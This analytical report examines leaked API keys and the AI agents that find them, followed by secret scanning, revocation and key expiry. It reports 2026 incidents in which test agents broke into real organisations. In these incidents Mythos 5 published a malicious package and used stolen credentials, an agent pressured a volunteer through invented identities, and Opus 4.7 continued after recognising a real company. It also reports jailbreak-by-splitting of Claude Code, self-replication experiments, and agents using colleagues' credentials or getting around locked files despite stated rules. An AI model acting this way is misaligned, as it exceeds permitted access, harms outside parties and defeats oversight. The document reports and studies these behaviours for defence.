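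Ordinary security mistakes seem to explain the keys' part in the intrusion well: a password with no expiry date, an administrative credential shared between clusters and a reusable VPN key. A human intruder could have exploited all of them. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

Krol's point is less convincing for OpenAI's part of the incident. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product. Skilled people find such flaws too, but it usually takes more effort than finding a password in a file.

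Delinea's position falls between the two and is the most persuasive. Every step exploited a known kind of weakness, and the hard part was finding an order in which the steps worked. Hundreds of agents could try different routes at the same time and share their results. It's reasonable to guess that this made the search easier, but nobody has measured how long a human team would have needed. It is much clearer that no person chose Hugging Face as a target, so a company that judges its risk by asking who would want to attack it would have missed this threat.

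Both companies that emphasise the agents' abilities stand to gain from doing so. OpenAI sells AI for defence and recommends its wider use, and an intrusion blamed on a new kind of threat is less embarrassing than one blamed on a badly isolated test. Its own report contains good evidence that poor isolation was the explanation. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents using the package store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

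## Other incidents and tests of what agents do with found keys

Agents other than OpenAI's also entered real systems in 2026 that no one had chosen as targets. In other cases, a person picked the victim and an agent carried out much of the attack, or a self-spreading program stole the keys without using AI. Researchers have also tested how well agents can use keys they find, and whether they use keys that nobody gave them.

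### Claude models in three organisations' systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model broke into a real organisation. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

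In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, this was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had told the models to attack the fictional company, not these organisations.

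In four runs, Opus 4.7, an older model, couldn't reach the fictional company and found a real company with the same name in its web address. It took credentials for the real company's applications and infrastructure, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model used those credentials to get in.

Mythos 5, a newer model, went further and published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was up for about an hour, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner that checks new packages for malware, run by a security company that the model hadn't known existed. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used the stolen credentials to enter more of the company's systems.

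Mythos 5 found it surprisingly hard to open the PyPI account. It needed an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so it tried several ways to get money to buy one. These all failed, but it eventually found an email provider that accepted it. With an exposed PyPI token, it would not have needed to open an account, just as leaked Hugging Face tokens let OpenAI's agents avoid signing up.

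The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets. It got into one company's application partly by reading credentials from a debug page that the company had left open to the internet. It later worked out that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That view seems fair for the early part of each run, since the models had good reason to think everything was fake. It's less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real but kept going. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's behaviour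 fell short.

Only the newest model stopped by itself, but Anthropic rightly warns against reading a trend into six runs of different exercises. The models ran without the filters and monitoring used in the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, though the incidents can't show that. The two organisations Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

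### Accounts that one agent left for others

AISI had a similar failure in its own tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

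In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents at AISI mostly created accounts instead of finding keys to existing ones. But one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts. OpenAI's agents had shared keys in a similar way, but on a message board inside the company's network.

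AISI had left internet access open and switched off the filters that model makers use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It hadn't told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior, since other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

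### Agents working for an attacker

In May 2026, Sysdig recorded an intruder moving from a Marimo notebook to an internal database, apparently with an AI agent doing much of the work (Clark, 2026, *AI agent at the wheel*). The victim was running Marimo on a machine that anyone on the internet could reach, and the program had a known flaw that let outsiders run commands.

On that machine the intruder found two cloud credentials. The intruder later fetched an SSH key, which is used to log in to other machines, from the victim's secrets store on AWS. The key gave access to a gateway to the victim's internal network, and a file on the gateway contained the database password. The intruder copied the database within two minutes of reaching the gateway. As at Hugging Face, the intruder got in through a software flaw and then used valid keys to go further.

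Clark says the attack took under an hour, but the times in the same account run from 18:23 to 19:32, or about 69 minutes. Sysdig recorded nothing for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a cloud key, which leaves about 20 minutes of recorded activity. Perhaps a person was moving the keys from one tool to another during the gap.

Sysdig saw the commands but not what was writing them, so the involvement of an agent is an inference, though a reasonable one. A note in Chinese among the commands translates as "See what else we can do". The commands were written so that another program could easily read the results. The intruder also requested a database table by a name that nothing on the machine had suggested, as if guessing from general knowledge. Clark concedes that a careful human programmer could produce some of these signs, but thinks the combination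 points clearly to AI. He doesn't say whether the victim was a real organisation or a decoy. Sysdig sells tools to detect such attacks.

Anthropic had already described agents using stolen credentials on a larger scale. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets, and Claude collected usernames and passwords, tried them on the victims' other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

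This was the product that ordinary customers use, unlike the models in the evaluation incidents. The operators got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude sometimes reported having credentials that didn't work. Outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% figure because Anthropic published few technical details.

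### The Shai-Hulud worms

Stolen tokens can spread an attack widely without an agent. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in the npm package library in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and posted what it found in a public repository. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread the worm to people who installed them.

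The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first outbreak. A second version followed in November, and the 33,185 different keys that GitGuardian recovered, described earlier, came from that version.

The worm needed only one kind of token to spread. It also collected other kinds, but people decided what to do with those, whereas Mythos 5 stole the security company's keys and used them in the same run. But the worm reached far more machines than any of the agents did.

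### Can agents find keys and copy themselves?

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure whether a model could spread by itself. It tested four groups of skills: obtaining resources such as computing power, copying a model's files out of a protected system, running the model on new machines, and staying on those machines. In 15 of 20 task families, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

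RepliBench scored these skills separately, so it couldn't show whether a model would get from a found key to a working copy of itself. Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent to break into a server, find its login details and use them to install a language model there. They had planted the login details in the server's web application, where the agent could read them only after exploiting a flaw.

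| Model | Runs | Refusals | Found the login details | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 34 | 9 |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which are 81% for Opus 4.6 and 19% for the larger Qwen model. If refusals count as failures, the larger Qwen model's rate falls to 7%. That model often refused because the task involved unauthorised access, but the researchers could avoid these refusals by describing the task differently.

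Claude Opus 4.5 found the login details every time it agreed to try, but usually failed to get the model running afterwards. Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually found the details and got the model running.

The Claude models had no access to their own files, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, nobody intervened after the first prompt, and Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine to three others on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time.

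A stolen machine is more useful to an agent that can do this, but the test was easier than real conditions in several ways. The researchers gave the agent its target, and every target had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The servers had no intrusion detection and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

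The size of a model's files may be less of an obstacle to agents than it seems. The larger Qwen model's files take up about 119 GB, and most successful agents copied them from the previous machine. But some noticed that the model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there, without anyone suggesting it. An agent running a public model therefore doesn't have to copy its files from the previous machine or find a key to download them.

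### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's network ranges test a longer attack. Each range is a simulated company network in which experts have arranged a series of weaknesses. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work out the rest of the attack on its own. On the 32-step range described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos later completed every range AISI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

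AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. These results therefore don't show how the models would fare against a company that was trying to stop them, where an intruder who tried every key it found might get caught.

AISI built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with no planted route for the agent to find. Its designers tried to make the network secure, and specialists reviewed the design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, in results published in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2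 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Compared with the older ranges, Zero Energy is much better evidence that an agent can get into a network nobody has deliberately weakened. It still had no active defenders, and AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. AISI also disclosed when it announced the result that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. The scores cover the whole attack, so they don't show how much of it depended on found keys and how much on software flaws.

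### Do models use keys that nobody gave them?

In all of these tests, the model was told to attack, so the results can't show what it would do with a key it came across during ordinary work. Agents can easily come across keys this way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools, which found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens.

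In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a language model playing the user and the computer. The user asked the agent to upload some code and open a pull request. The agent's own credential didn't work, but a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in one to six of the 100 sessions.

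DeepSeek V4 Pro did this most often. In one session, its reasoning included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts," and it opened the request in the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the request, the agent used the colleague's account again to close it.

The true rate may be higher than 6%, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have shown it the colleague's credential. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measures separately how often agents saw a credential and how often they then used it. The experiment placed an administrator's password in a database and gave agents tasks that their own permissions sometimes didn't allow. Agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, or about 23%. But two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and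 Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24, so the figure is weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

The highest rates come from *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that serve several people and keep notes from past sessions. The researchers replaced the current user's login for one app with another person's. The notes presented it as one of the user's own saved credentials, and only the username showed that it belonged to someone else. Each of the seven models acted in the other person's account in 80% to 94% of runs. One agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every check the test used to score success.

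This looks more like mistaken identity than willingness to break a rule, because the agent had read in the notes that the login was there to use. In a more natural setup, where the agent searched a shared collection of notes, it often found other people's credentials but almost never used them. When the researchers put the user's own login beside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and none for Claude Sonnet 5.

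OpenAI has looked for the same behaviour in its own staff's work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using simulated tools. In one task, the user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret token from its settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

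Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour most relevant here. Searching for a key isn't always wrong, and the card gives no figure for how often Astra went on to use one.

In a separate test, the models ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that might have stopped some of the attempts.

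### How much do instructions help?

Three of these sources compare the same model with and without an explicit rule, but only the comparison by So and colleagues involves credentials. Lim and Neo tested a rule against changing locked files. In a simulation described in OpenAI's system card, AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects during a hacking exercise. AISI then changed the exercise's terms to forbid internet use more clearly.

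| What the model did | Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used another person's login | DeepSeek Flash | 31 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 28 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Got around a file lock | GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 to 94 of 100 | None |
| | Kimi K3 | 87 to 94 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Attacked targets outside the exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 |

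The rule worked least well for credentials, probably because the models didn't realise they were breaking it. It told them to use a stored login only if it belonged to the user, but the notes implied that every login did. Writing the owner's name beside each login worked much better, cutting misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one in otherwise identical notes. Much of the misuse came back when the researchers wrote the wrong name, so the label has to come from a reliable record of who logged in.

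Kimi K3's failures were different. In one session it acknowledged the rule against editing the locked file, called it "a hard constraint" and then looked for ways around it, so a clearer rule wouldn't have helped.

The AISI result supports Anthropic's guess that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were out of bounds. The support is only indirect, because AISI tested another company's model, Astra, which often considered that its environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, it might behave better with real ones. However, Mythos 5 also reasoned that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

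## Stopping leaks and cancelling leaked keys

A leaked key can do harm only while it works, so its owner can limit the damage by keeping it from becoming public or by cancelling it quickly afterwards. Both require finding the key first. Secret scanners are programs that do this by searching text for strings that are probably credentials.

### How a scanner recognises a key

Keys are easiest to find when they have a distinctive format. Many services begin each key with the same few characters, which a scanner can search for. Cloudflare adopted such a format in April 2026, according to its *API tokens now detectable by secret scanning tools* (2026), and GitHub had already done so for the same reason. A distinctive format also reduces false matches. Demir and colleagues found that most of the apparent Telegram keys they collected worked, but almost none of the apparent GitHub tokens did, because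 the scanner accepted nearly any 40-character string as a GitHub token.

If a key has no distinctive format, a scanner can test how random it looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a random 40-character key made of letters, digits and a couple of symbols typically scores about 4.8. A scanner that flags everything above 4 would catch the key and ignore the word. It would also flag harmless random strings, such as the codes websites use to track visits. It would miss every eight-character password, however random, because a string that short can't score above 3.

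The scanner can then check a suspected key with its issuer, usually by seeing whether the service accepts a harmless request. This removes most false alarms, but GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists no such check for passwords, private keys or database logins. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the critical secrets it finds have no available check, so a team that deals only with confirmed secrets would overlook nearly half of them.

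Some of these limits are a matter of policy. A code host might reasonably not want to test leaked logins by connecting to its users' databases, though Truffle Security does test logins this way. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that the company tried 6,802 logins for MongoDB, a popular database, and 6,121 still worked.

Scanners' false alarm rates depend heavily on what they look for. The scanner that Gu and colleagues used to find tokens is usually right, but fewer than one in five of the apps they suspected of printing stored keys did so. The keys a scanner misses are harder to count, because somebody has to find them another way.

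### What scanners miss

An ordinary password has no fixed format and may not look random. GitHub uses an AI model to look for passwords, but it can't confirm that they work.

Encoding also hides keys from scanners. Base64, a common encoding, rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so an encoded key no longer matches the usual format. GitHub looks for Base64 versions of AWS access keys and Anthropic's standard API keys, but not of Anthropic's administrator keys or Alibaba Cloud's keys.

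A scanner that reads the whole notebook file is less likely than a human reviewer to miss a token printed in the saved output, though it probably won't find one in a screenshot.

Datasets take more work to scan because many are in compressed formats. Truffle Security had to convert tables, archives and other files into plain text before it could search them. It tried to scan about 815,000 dataset repositories on Hugging Face, and about 670,000 scans finished without errors.

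Hugging Face's scanner runs on each new or modified file, according to Leon in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets*. It would miss keys in files last changed before the scans began, unless the company also scanned its older files. The company may have done so, since its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* says that it scans "all repos and commits".

### Before a commit, at upload and after publication

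The best time to catch a key is before a commit, while it's still only on the developer's machine. A scanner can check each commit and block it if it finds a key. The key then never enters the repository's history, so nobody has to cancel it. But every developer has to install the scanner, and anyone in a hurry can skip it. It's also hard to measure how much these scanners help, because the people who install them are probably careful already and nobody counts the keys that never leave a laptop.

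Dataset publishers can do something similar by scanning a collection before they upload it. Ayrey calls this "the cheapest step in the pipeline".

GitHub's push protection acts at the next stage, the upload, and refuses changes if it recognises a key in them. The developer can override the block, but GitHub then shows an alert on the repository's security page. An organisation can also require a reviewer to approve each override. GitHub doesn't say in its description of this option how often developers override the block, so it's hard to judge how many leaks push protection prevents. Some overrides will also be harmless, such as when the "key" is a made-up example.

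Push protection covers only recent versions of each key format, because older formats cause more false alarms, so a developer who uploads an old key may get no warning. Many leaks still get through: GitGuardian found 28.6 million credentials in public commits in 2025. Nobody knows how high that number would have been without push protection, so it isn't evidence that push protection has failed.

Speed matters much more once a key is public. Codatus saw a stranger use a key six minutes after it became public on GitHub. A warning email might reach the owner in that time, but the owner may be asleep, so the most useful response at this stage is one that doesn't depend on the owner.

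### Reporting a key to its issuer

A code host that finds a leaked key can report it to the company that issued it, and the company can then cancel the key. GitHub makes these reports by default for all public repositories and public npm packages. The reports don't appear on the repository's security page, so the owner may first hear about the leak from the issuer.

GitLab, another code host, has a similar system. According to GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets*, it scans code for keys, identifies the ones that can be cancelled automatically, and sends each of those to its issuer.

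The issuer decides what to do with the report. Supabase, which hosts databases, cancels the key and tells the customer. According to GitHub, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, does the same. AWS restricts some of what the key can do and leaves the owner to cancel it.

GitHub's list of supported keys, which had 532 entries in November 2026, shows which companies receive reports of leaked keys. They include Anthropic, AWS and Alibaba Cloud, which matter for AI work. GitHub also blocks their keys at upload. The list doesn't show what a company does with a report.

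| Key | Does GitHub block it at upload? | Does GitHub report it to the issuer? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API key | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic administrator key | Yes | Yes |
| AWS long-term access key | Yes | Yes |
| AWS temporary credentials | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud access key | Yes | Yes |
| 1Password service account token | Yes | No |

The AWS gap isn't very serious, because temporary credentials soon expire. The last row is more surprising, because GitHub doesn't report leaked service account tokens to 1Password, even though they can open passwords stored in the company's password manager.

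By January 2025, GitHub could also recognise Hugging Face user tokens and Azure OpenAI keys, according to its *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025). Recognising a key lets GitHub warn the repository's owner, but GitHub doesn't necessarily tell the issuer. Developers who rent GPUs from a serverless platform such as Modal should check the list for its tokens rather than assume that someone will cancel a leaked one.

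These systems cover only the places the host searches. GitHub doesn't search datasets on Hugging Face, and Truffle Security found 349 working GitHub tokens there, 223 of which could change code. According to GitHub's *Revocation*, anyone who finds such a token can submit it to GitHub, which cancels it and notifies the owner, but this depends on someone finding the token and choosing to report it.

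Truffle Security also checked the datasets for npm and PyPI tokens and found none that worked. Those package registries may cancel leaked tokens quickly. Ayrey doesn't say how many cancelled tokens the scan found, so it may also be that few such tokens got into the datasets.

### What Hugging Face scans and cancels

After Lasso found 1,681 working hub tokens in 2023, Lanyado argued that Hugging Face should scan for exposed tokens continually and cancel them or tell their owners. According to TechTarget, the company blamed users for posting their tokens, but promised more precise permissions and said it was working with GitHub and others to keep valid tokens out of public code. In 2024, after the break-in at Spaces, Hugging Face said it had improved its ability to find leaked tokens and "proactively invalidate them".

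Since then the company has built much of what Lanyado asked for. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, as it stood in June 2026, says that the site runs Truffle Security's scanner, TruffleHog, on every upload. The scanner looks for many companies' keys as well as Hugging Face's own. If it finds one that works, the site emails the person who uploaded it. Users can turn these emails off, and they get none if the scanner can't test a key because of, say, a network error, even though the key may work.

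According to Ayrey, Hugging Face automatically cancels one of its own tokens as soon as someone from an organisation on its Enterprise plan uploads it to a public repository or storage bucket. Anyone else who uploads one gets only the email.

By August 2026, Hugging Face also let anyone who found a hub token cancel it, even if they had no rights over the account. The token stops working everywhere immediately, and the owner gets an email. A person can submit many tokens at once, so a security company could cancel thousands without contacting each owner. A thief could also cancel a stolen token to break somebody's service, but could often do more harm by using it.

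When an enterprise administrator revokes a member's token, the token loses access only to that organisation, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*. It still gives access to the member's personal repositories and those of any other organisation it covers. Taking only this step after a leak would protect the organisation but leave a working token in public.

Truffle Security scanned Hugging Face's public datasets and found 787 working Hugging Face tokens that this system had let through. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. Truffle Security sells the scanner, so it gains from a large total, but it is also Hugging Face's partner, which gives it less reason to embarrass the company, and it counted only tokens that passed a test.

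Ayrey sums up much of the problem as "Detected, notified, but never revoked". That fits the 63 tokens that people had leaked in their own datasets. But about 700 others came from elsewhere, such as public code that someone had collected to train models. The site would email whoever uploaded the dataset about those tokens, but that person may have no idea who owns them, so the owner may never learn of the leak.

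### Why did the 14 write tokens still work?

The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agent found in July 2026 were in a public dataset on the site that had issued them. Hugging Face doesn't mention these tokens in its disclosure of 16 July. It says only that it cancelled the affected credentials, and it advises users to replace their tokens. In its account of the discovery, OpenAI doesn't explain why the 14 tokens still worked.

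Hugging Face's policy probably explains why the tokens still worked. OpenAI refers to the tokens' "associated accounts", so they belonged to more than one person, and most of the owners were probably not the dataset's uploader. If the scanner detected the tokens, it would have emailed the uploader, and the tokens would have kept working unless the uploader acted. The scanner may also have missed them because the file was old or a check failed. Ayrey doesn't say whether any of the 14 were among the 787 that Truffle Security found, but public datasets contained 237 working write tokens, so the agent didn't need unusual luck to find some.

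Hugging Face could prevent this failure by cancelling any of its own tokens that it finds in a public repository, no matter who uploaded them. It issued the tokens, so it doesn't need another company's help, and it already does this for its Enterprise customers. The company has improved its scanning since July, and its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, added support for storage buckets to TruffleHog. These changes help find keys, but Hugging Face's scanner already finds many that nobody cancels.

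### Keys that work for years

GitGuardian has the best figures on how long leaked keys keep working. It records keys that worked when it found them and retests them later.

| Year GitGuardian found the key | Share still working at the latest test |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The keys from 2022 had also been tested a year earlier, in January 2025, when nearly 70% still worked, according to GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). So fewer than one in ten of the keys that worked then stopped working over the following year. By contrast, 23% of the keys found in 2025 had already stopped working. Most owners who cancel a leaked key seem to do it early, and those who don't may never do it.

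GitGuardian's headline that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid is slightly overstated, because the 64% applies only to keys that the company had confirmed as working in 2022. The sample excludes keys that an issuer cancelled before GitGuardian could test them. The figures therefore mostly cover cases where automatic cancellation didn't work, and are of little use for judging how well it works overall.

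Even so, they suggest that cancelling keys is a bigger problem than finding them. GitGuardian had found all of these keys and knew they worked. Suppose scanners find 90 of every 100 leaked keys and, as in the 2022 group, 36% of those get cancelled. That stops 32 keys. Perfect scanning would raise the number to 36, while cancelling 90% of the keys scanners already find would raise it to 81.

There are two good objections to this. First, GitGuardian knew about the keys, but their owners may not have. Zhou and colleagues' tracking of Python packages suggests that many developers never notice a leak. Some keys therefore stay active because nobody has reached the right person. Second, the sample contains only keys that a scanner can recognise and test. Passwords with no fixed format may still be harder to find than to cancel.

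GitGuardian also has a commercial reason to stress what happens after detection, because it sells products for managing credentials. GitGuardian (2026) blames the surviving keys on a lack of "governance". But Ayrey's findings also suggest that the main problem comes after detection, and they come from a competitor whose best-known product is a scanner. This evidence suggests that revocation is a bigger weakness than detection for API keys and access tokens with a recognisable format. Agents used keys and tokens of this kind in most of the early steps of the July intrusion.

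Copying makes cancellation even more important. Truffle Security found 221,303 different working credentials in Hugging Face's public datasets, and 44% of them were in more than one dataset. Somebody had pasted one of these keys, for the blockchain service Infura, into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation was included in a public collection of chats that other people reused, so the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. Cancelling the key would make every copy useless at once, while deleting it from one dataset would leave it in the other 1,130.

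### The cost of cancelling a key without warning

Some owners leave a leaked key working because they're afraid that replacing it will cause an outage. GitGuardian gives this as the main reason. A key that an online shop uses to take payments may also be in a reporting tool, a backup script and a program that a former employee wrote. If nobody has a full list of where the key is used, the only way to find the last copy may be to cancel the key and see what breaks.

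The safe way to replace a key is to create a new one, move every program over to it and only then cancel the old one, which can take days. If the issuer automatically cancels the key first, programs still using it stop working, and the customer may only find out when, for example, their online shop can't take payments.

HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, accepted the risk that deactivating a leaked token will break something that uses it. HubSpot's *Public Beta* (2024) announced a public trial, starting in October 2024, in which the company automatically deactivates tokens that are publicly exposed in GitHub repositories. It notifies the affected customers and their technical contacts, who will probably have to repair whatever stops working.

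AWS's partial restrictions may let the owner's programs keep running, but a thief can still use whatever the restrictions leave open. An email asking the owner to act is even less disruptive, but GitGuardian's figures show how often leaked keys stay valid when nobody is forced to cancel them.

Immediate cancellation seems the better default for a key that anyone can copy from a public page. If this causes an outage, the owner can usually end it by creating a new key, but nobody can take back stolen data. The case for immediate cancellation is weaker where an outage could endanger people, such as at a hospital, and the issuer might reasonably phone such customers first.

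Cancelling many old keys may not cause an outage. Truffle Security's database logins mostly led to small databases, many with names that suggested tutorials or practice projects, and the median MongoDB cluster held 2.8 MB. The owners have probably forgotten these databases, so they are unlikely to cancel the keys themselves. An issuer can often see when a customer last used a key, and could start by cancelling leaked keys that had been idle for months before they leaked. Google did something similar in 2026 with its unrestricted API keys, blocking the long-unused ones first.

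## Limiting what a leaked key can do

Cancelling a leaked key helps only if somebody learns of the leak in time. An owner can limit the damage from unnoticed leaks by making each key expire soon, giving it few permissions or a small budget, or restricting where it works. Some of these limits stopped an agent during a real intrusion, but the evidence for others is mainly advice from people who sell them.

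### Credentials issued for one job

A program doesn't need to store a permanent key if the platform it runs on can confirm what it is. When a training job starts, for example, the platform can issue a signed statement identifying it as the sewing-machine project's job. The program presents the statement to the service it needs. The service checks the signature, looks up what that job may do, and returns a credential that expires within minutes or hours. Akeyless, which sells such a system, lists cloud roles and Kubernetes accounts among the identities that these programs, which engineers call workloads, can use to prove what they are.

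A developer who uses temporary credentials has no permanent key to upload by accident. A temporary credential can still end up in a log or a notebook's saved output, but it has usually expired by the time a stranger reads it.

The npm package library, which the Shai-Hulud worms used to spread, tightened its token rules in late 2025. GitHub, which owns npm, made new tokens that can publish packages expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most. In December it cancelled the older "classic" tokens, which had no expiry date. Developers can also avoid storing a token by setting npm to accept releases from one named automated job. The shorter lifetimes make a forgotten token less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop a worm that uses each token as soon as it finds one.

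METR also made its credentials expire sooner after someone stole its model key. Many organisations still use long-lived credentials. GitGuardian reports that 60.4% of the identities (accounts of people or software) in its data held long-lived secrets. The company sells tools for managing secrets, and its customers may not be typical.

### How much time a thief gets

Some invented numbers show what expiry changes. A thief can use a key from the moment of finding it until it expires or the owner cancels it, whichever comes first. If every time counts from the moment of the leak, then:

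```
usable time = (earlier of expiry and revocation) - (time until the key is found)
```

If the result is negative, the usable time is zero, because the key stopped working before anyone found it.

Suppose the sewing-machine developer leaks a key with no expiry date and cancels it 90 days later. Now suppose the developer had instead leaked a key that expires after an hour, just after receiving it.

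| Key | Found after one day | Found after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry, revoked after 90 days | 89 days | 89 days, 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| Expires after one hour | None | 50 minutes |

How fast a thief finds a permanent key hardly matters, but a one-hour key expires before a slow thief finds it and leaves a fast one 50 minutes to use it. Agents and automated scanners make the fast case more likely. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a group of AI agents to collect other people's credentials on that scale. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would mean about 280 every 50 minutes.

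At the rate of the theft from METR, about $1,190 an hour, the thief would use roughly $990 worth of model calls in 50 minutes and over $2.5 million worth in 89 days.

An hour is long enough to steal data or more keys, though. The intruder whom Sysdig watched in May 2026 copied a database within two minutes of reaching the gateway to it. So a one-hour key that can read every stored secret is still dangerous, and its owner has to limit what it permits as well as how long it lasts.

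Revocation can also take longer than it appears to. A post listed on a security blog's *API-Security* page reported in May 2026 that Google API keys kept working for 23 minutes after their owners deleted them. If an owner deleted such a key ten minutes after a thief found it, the thief would have 33 minutes to use it instead of the ten the owner would expect.

### An intruder who can request more

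The main weakness of short-lived credentials is that an intruder who controls a machine can keep requesting new ones in its name, as with the cloud roles described earlier. The July intrusion is an example. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an independent analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents requested some of their most useful tokens through the cluster's normal, documented procedure and didn't have to steal them. These tokens were valid for 24 hours.

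The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, so three of these tokens in a row would have covered that whole time. If each token had lasted only an hour, the agents would have needed about 60, which a program could manage without much difficulty.

An intruder in this position can keep using credentials until the owner removes the intruder from the machine, no matter how soon each credential expires. After that, short lifetimes help, because any temporary credentials the intruder copied soon stop working.

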